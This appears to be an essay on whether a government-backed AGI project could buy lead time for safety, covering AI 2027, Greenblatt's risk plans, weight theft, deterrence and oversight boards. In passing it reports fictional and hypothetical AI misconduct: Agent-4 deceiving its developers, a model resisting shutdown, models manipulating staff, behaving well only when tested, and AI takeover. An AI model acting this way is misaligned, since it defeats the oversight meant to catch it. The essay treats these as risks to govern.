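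In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give the project its highest priority rating, so suppliers would have to fill the project's orders first. The proposal would help several companies at once and sets aside no time for safety. Congress could therefore accept Aschenbrenner's security arguments and fund a project with no plan to use its lead as he wants.

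### How *AI 2027* spends a lead

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario with two endings. In one, OpenBrain, a fictional American company with state backing, slows down. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and by October the leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, is only about two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and someone leaks this to the press. A committee of company and government leaders has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

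In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who confirm that Agent-4 has been deceiving the company. OpenBrain therefore shuts it down and goes back to older, weaker models. The company then builds new models that reason in readable text, which lets researchers notice misalignment as it develops.

By December the delay has used up most of the lead. The president invokes the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies. Most of their compute goes to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. OpenBrain pulls ahead again and eventually builds a superintelligence that follows the committee's wishes.

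By a rough calculation, pooling could give OpenBrain a six-month lead over DeepCent in ten months. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, which implies that OpenBrain's 2.5 times as much would make its research about 1.6 times as fast. If the two companies had been moving at the same speed, OpenBrain would gain 0.6 months of lead each month. A sponsor that waited until it needed a pause would therefore probably be too late. Aschenbrenner also thinks an early start is better, because a merged project needs a couple of years to organise itself and improve its security.

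In the other ending, the same committee has the same lead and evidence but keeps using Agent-4, and AI eventually kills everyone. The lead lets the committee slow down but doesn't determine whether it does.

A scenario isn't evidence that events would go this way. *AI 202X*, a later response to the scenario, quotes a note in which Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they don't endorse many of the actions in the slowdown ending and that its technical assumptions are optimistic. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, considers it plausible that a model like Agent-4 would resist being shut down. If so, a state-backed developer would have to use its lead before it had such a model, when the evidence of danger would be weaker and a pause harder to justify.

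### Greenblatt's plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, compares how much time different levels of political will would provide. Plan B is the closest to state backing. The last column gives his rough guesses at the chance that AI takes over.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
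| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government, which makes lead time a top priority | 1 to 3 years | 13% |
| C | The leading company, which spends much of its own lead | A lead of 2 to 9 months | 20% |
| D | A few concerned employees of the leading company | About 3% of its compute | 45% |

By these guesses, moving from Plan C to Plan B lowers the risk by 7 percentage points. Moving from Plan D to Plan C lowers it by 25 points, and a company might be able to make that move without a longer lead. Willingness to use a lead for safety appears to matter more than the government's help in extending it. But the plans differ in several ways, so the numbers don't measure the separate effect of either.

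In describing Plan B, Greenblatt assumes that the extra years of lead time go to reducing the risk of misalignment. But the government might want the lead for other reasons, and if those were military, it might not agree to use the time this way.

### Theft of model weights

A rival that steals a finished model's weights gets the product of an expensive training run for almost nothing. Aschenbrenner thinks the threat of theft is enough to justify a government project, because a private company probably can't keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. RAND researchers also found that companies may be unable to stop such a theft without government help.

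*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure a national project, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in an interview that he had heard much the same from the companies' own security experts. He said the security measures that might work would slow a company down in its race with competitors. Outsiders can't check these claims, and the people making them want stronger security. But if the claims are right, a developer could use extra slack for better protection as well as for alignment research.

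A pause also gives spies more time to steal the champion's best model. Suppose they have a 5 percent chance of succeeding each month. Over a six-month pause, the chance of a theft is 26 percent. If the champion first spends two months improving security, and this lowers the monthly chance to 1 percent during the pause, the chance over all eight months is 15 percent. The champion would need a lead of at least eight months to follow this plan.

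Methods may be even harder to protect than weights. Aschenbrenner thinks American methods could soon be worth as much as a tenfold increase in compute, but that someone could explain the essential ones in an hour's phone call. Stolen methods also stay useful for longer, because a rival can use them to build its own later models, while stolen weights become outdated once the champion trains a better model.

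His remedy includes extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom for researchers to leave. These restrictions could make a pause less likely. The slowdown in *AI 2027* begins with a leak to the press, and secrecy like that at Los Alamos would discourage such leaks. A secret project would need another way for worried staff to reach someone who could stop the work.

Forethought isn't convinced that better security requires merging AI companies into one project, since the government could protect several companies or require them to protect themselves. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, but it could also be larger, giving spies more staff and buildings to target. China would also have more reason to attack it. Forethought therefore expects a merger to help more against less capable thieves than against China.

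### What a rival state might do

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons to avoid one. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China would understand it too, and might go to war to stop an American project from succeeding. Katzke and Futerman add that the winner might lose control of its AI, or use it to undermine democracy at home. They conclude that both countries would do better to cooperate.

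Aschenbrenner replies that an agreement would be unstable. When the superpowers limited their nuclear weapons in the 1980s, each kept thousands, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. He argues that an agreement on AI would be more like one that left each side with no weapons, because a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage within months.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that a country is tempted to break an agreement to pause AI development only if racing alone is safe enough. Suppose winning the race is worth 1, losing it is worth −1, losing control of the AI is worth −9 to both sides, and a joint pause is worth 0. If the chance of losing control is q, a country that races alone can expect (1 − q) − 9q, which is positive only if q is below 10 percent. Above that, neither country gains by breaking an agreement that the other is keeping.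 But if either expects the other to break it, it does better to race too, so both still need a way to check that the other is complying.

A lead can make a deal between the two sides less likely. If they are evenly matched, both prefer a joint pause to a race at any level of risk. But if one has an 80 percent chance of winning, its expected payoff from racing is 0.6(1 − q) − 9q, where q is the risk, so it prefers to race whenever q is below 6.25 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, a sponsor that wanted a deal but couldn't trust its rival would no longer want one if its champion's lead grew that large. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is far enough ahead also turns down a bargain.

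The 10 percent threshold depends on how bad a disaster is compared with losing the prize. If the harm from losing control equals the benefit of winning, the threshold rises to 50 percent. The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If China's leaders thought it was 3 percent, they would have a reason to cheat even if American leaders thought it was 30 percent.

Aschenbrenner wants to negotiate too, but only after the United States has clearly won. In Situational Awareness, he proposes that the United States then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for China accepting safety rules. He thinks China would have no choice but to agree. But China would also have no way to make the United States keep its promises, and if it foresaw this, it might try to stop the project while it still could.

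*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how a state might stop a rival that seemed close to dominance through AI. It could begin with spying and covert sabotage of training runs. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this threat to deter each side from making a bid for control, and they call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". They criticise the idea of an American Manhattan Project because it assumes that rivals would let the project finish.

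A state may not be able to keep extending the lead of the AI developer it backs, because at some point a rival state might attack rather than fall further behind. A pause might not reassure the rival either, unless it could see that the developer had stopped.

Aschenbrenner partly agrees. He expects the incentive to strike first to be tremendous, and wants the government to protect the data centres against sabotage or attack. He disagrees about whether protection could work. A rival might also hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres, and couldn't easily tell when a project had become dangerous enough to justify risking war.

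So far, China doesn't seem to be responding as either side of this debate expects. *How did Leopold do?*, a check of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, concludes that Chinese companies have become much more competitive since 2024 but finds little or no evidence that the Chinese government is making an all-out push for AGI. The apparent lack of a government push weakens the case for an urgent American project. An openly declared American project could change China's attitude, as Forethought expects it would.

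### Holding the rival back

A sponsor can also widen the gap by slowing the rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slowing the rival is better than speeding up the champion because it adds time without making the champion's own systems more dangerous. Amodei makes a similar argument for export controls on chips. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, he says the controls would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully.

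Export controls don't widen a state-backed company's lead over its domestic rivals. Amodei argues that laws and industry standards could manage the race between companies in democratic countries, so no company would need special treatment. Export controls would then provide the time, and the laws and standards would require companies to use it for safety. In late 2026 he was still asking Congress for those laws, and without them the companies could use all of that time to race one another.

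Aschenbrenner supports export controls but doubted in 2024 that they would keep China out of the race. He thought the older manufacturing process available to China was good enough, even if it cost more. By his figures, making the processor accounts for less than 5 percent of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips make up 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre. If the manufacturing cost tripled, the chip would cost at most 10 percent more and the data centre about 6 percent more. Because higher manufacturing costs alone would hardly slow China down, the controls have to work by limiting how many chips it can make or buy.

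Chinese policy has added to China's shortage of AI chips. According to *How did Leopold do?*, the government has discouraged or delayed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, apparently to help Huawei, its national champion in chipmaking. If so, backing a national chipmaker has slowed the country's AI developers, who would probably have preferred the imported chips.

### The power of a single project

Forethought thinks merging the Western developers would probably do more harm than good, but is very uncertain. Its main objection is that a single project would concentrate too much power. No competitor would have the skill and motive to expose the project's misconduct, and people outside it would have worse access to advanced AI. A small group might use the project's systems to seize control of the government, perhaps by giving them secret loyalties that nobody else could detect.

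Aschenbrenner argues almost the opposite. He fears that a company's chief executive could use superintelligence to overthrow the government, and he trusts the laws, courts and military traditions that have restrained the American state so far. A private monopoly would be worse than a project that answered to Congress and the courts. But Forethought compares the project with several regulated companies, and asks what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring the checks on it.

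Competition might also encourage safety. Companies publish safety research to look responsible, and they gain customers if they can show that their systems are safer. A merger would end these pressures along with the race.

Forethought suggests limiting how far ahead any developer can get. The leader would have to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in methods) as its best model. This would prevent a developer from gaining overwhelming power, but also from building the wide lead that Aschenbrenner wants the champion to use. Forethought accepts that it could be wrong about the merger, for instance if only a single project could be made secure or if regulation failed to slow the domestic race.

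### Terms that would force a project to stop

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, sets out rules that could make such a project stop, but takes no position on whether the government should create one. A single project can follow strict rules without being overtaken by a less careful domestic competitor.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by asking a designated colleague to stop it. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Increasingly senior people would have to approve extending the pause, and the project's board would make the final decision. Staff could also challenge a decision anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to try to resolve the dispute.

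Other pauses would be automatic. The project would stop when it reached capabilities defined in advance as too dangerous to develop further without new safeguards. It would also stop at four kinds of checkpoint: before the first stage of training, after it, before using the model internally, and before giving the model access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint the developers would have to present a *safety case*, an argument backed by evidence that the risk was below an agreed limit. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

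These rules put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. If each of the four checkpoints took six weeks, they would delay a single model by 24 weeks, or about five and a half months. The average American lead over China is seven months, so delaying one generation of models this way could use up most of it.

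Two teams would check the project's work. Internal auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would examine whether the safety methods worked and whether staff followed the rules. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint but take no part in deciding whether to accept that risk, so that the desire to continue would not influence the estimate.

A fixed payment for passing a safety review, with no bonus for speed, would support these rules. If the sponsor also covered the champion's costs during any pause the board ordered, the champion would lose little by waiting.

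Payment for results also gives the champion a reason to look for a test its model can pass. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 60 percent of the time. The model would have a 40 percent chance of passing on one attempt, but a 78 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts if the results were independent. The contract would have to limit repeat attempts, or require the champion to explain and fix each failure before trying again. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason, so the review couldn't rely on its behaviour alone.

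### Who could enforce them

A sponsor in a hurry could get around these terms by rewriting a contract, appointing a more cooperative inspector or declaring an emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants Congress to give the board legal authority to block training and internal use. She would model its appointments partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party.

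That board's weakness is that the Energy Department must respond to its recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can make binding decisions, is a better model for the project's board. But even the Commission isn't safe from a president who dislikes its decisions. In June 2025, Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson before Hanson's term ended.

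Dismissing board members could help the president more or less depending on how the law counts votes. Suppose the board has five seats and approval requires four votes. If two members object, the project must stop. If the president dismisses both and the law requires approval from four-fifths of the remaining members, the other three can approve the work. If the law always requires four votes, they can't, and the president has to persuade the Senate to confirm at least one replacement. That would take time and force a public argument, though a Senate that feared China might agree quickly.

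Under this plan, the president could halt training, but the board would decide when it could resume. A president could still overrule the board if the people running the data centre obeyed the president instead of the law. Congress could strengthen the board by releasing the project's money in stages and requiring the board's approval for each one, since a president couldn't easily find that much money elsewhere.

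Allies could provide another check. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* considers a project that several democratic governments sponsor and oversee together. If one of them supplied essential chips and could refuse to let training continue, an American president couldn't change the safety terms alone. Aschenbrenner also wants allies to take part, and cites the secret wartime agreement in which Britain and the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons without each other's consent. But allies that feared the same rival might be in as much of a hurry as the United States.

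### From a national champion to a verified slowdown

A rival state has the strongest reason to make sure that an American project really slows down. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, relies on this incentive. The United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and each checks that the other complies. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, unlike the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

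The recommendation also drops the idea of a single state-backed developer. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly, and that Kokotajlo wants them to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. Aschenbrenner would keep the methods secret as well as the weights, because he thinks the United States would lose its lead if the methods leaked. A smaller lead matters less under a verified slowdown, but if the deal collapsed, China would already have the methods.

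Kokotajlo concedes that the politics are difficult. One objection is that the United States has little reason to give up an advantage. In a LessWrong discussion, *AI 2040: Is it actually a deal?*, a defender of the plan accepts that the trailing country generally has more reason to want an agreement than the leading one. State backing that widened an American developer's lead might therefore make China more willing to negotiate and the United States less willing.

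The proposal that Aschenbrenner called fanciful would at least gain time more directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft treaty text for a delay that could last decades, far longer than any lead a sponsor could buy. The treaty would also require the United States to give up its lead. AI Futures Project has worked on smaller steps that wouldn't need a treaty. In August 2026 it published tentative proposals for regulating American developers, and in November it published a plan to slow AI development by moving compute to other uses. Like Amodei's proposed law, these would apply to every leading American company, so none of them would need to become a champion before slowing down.
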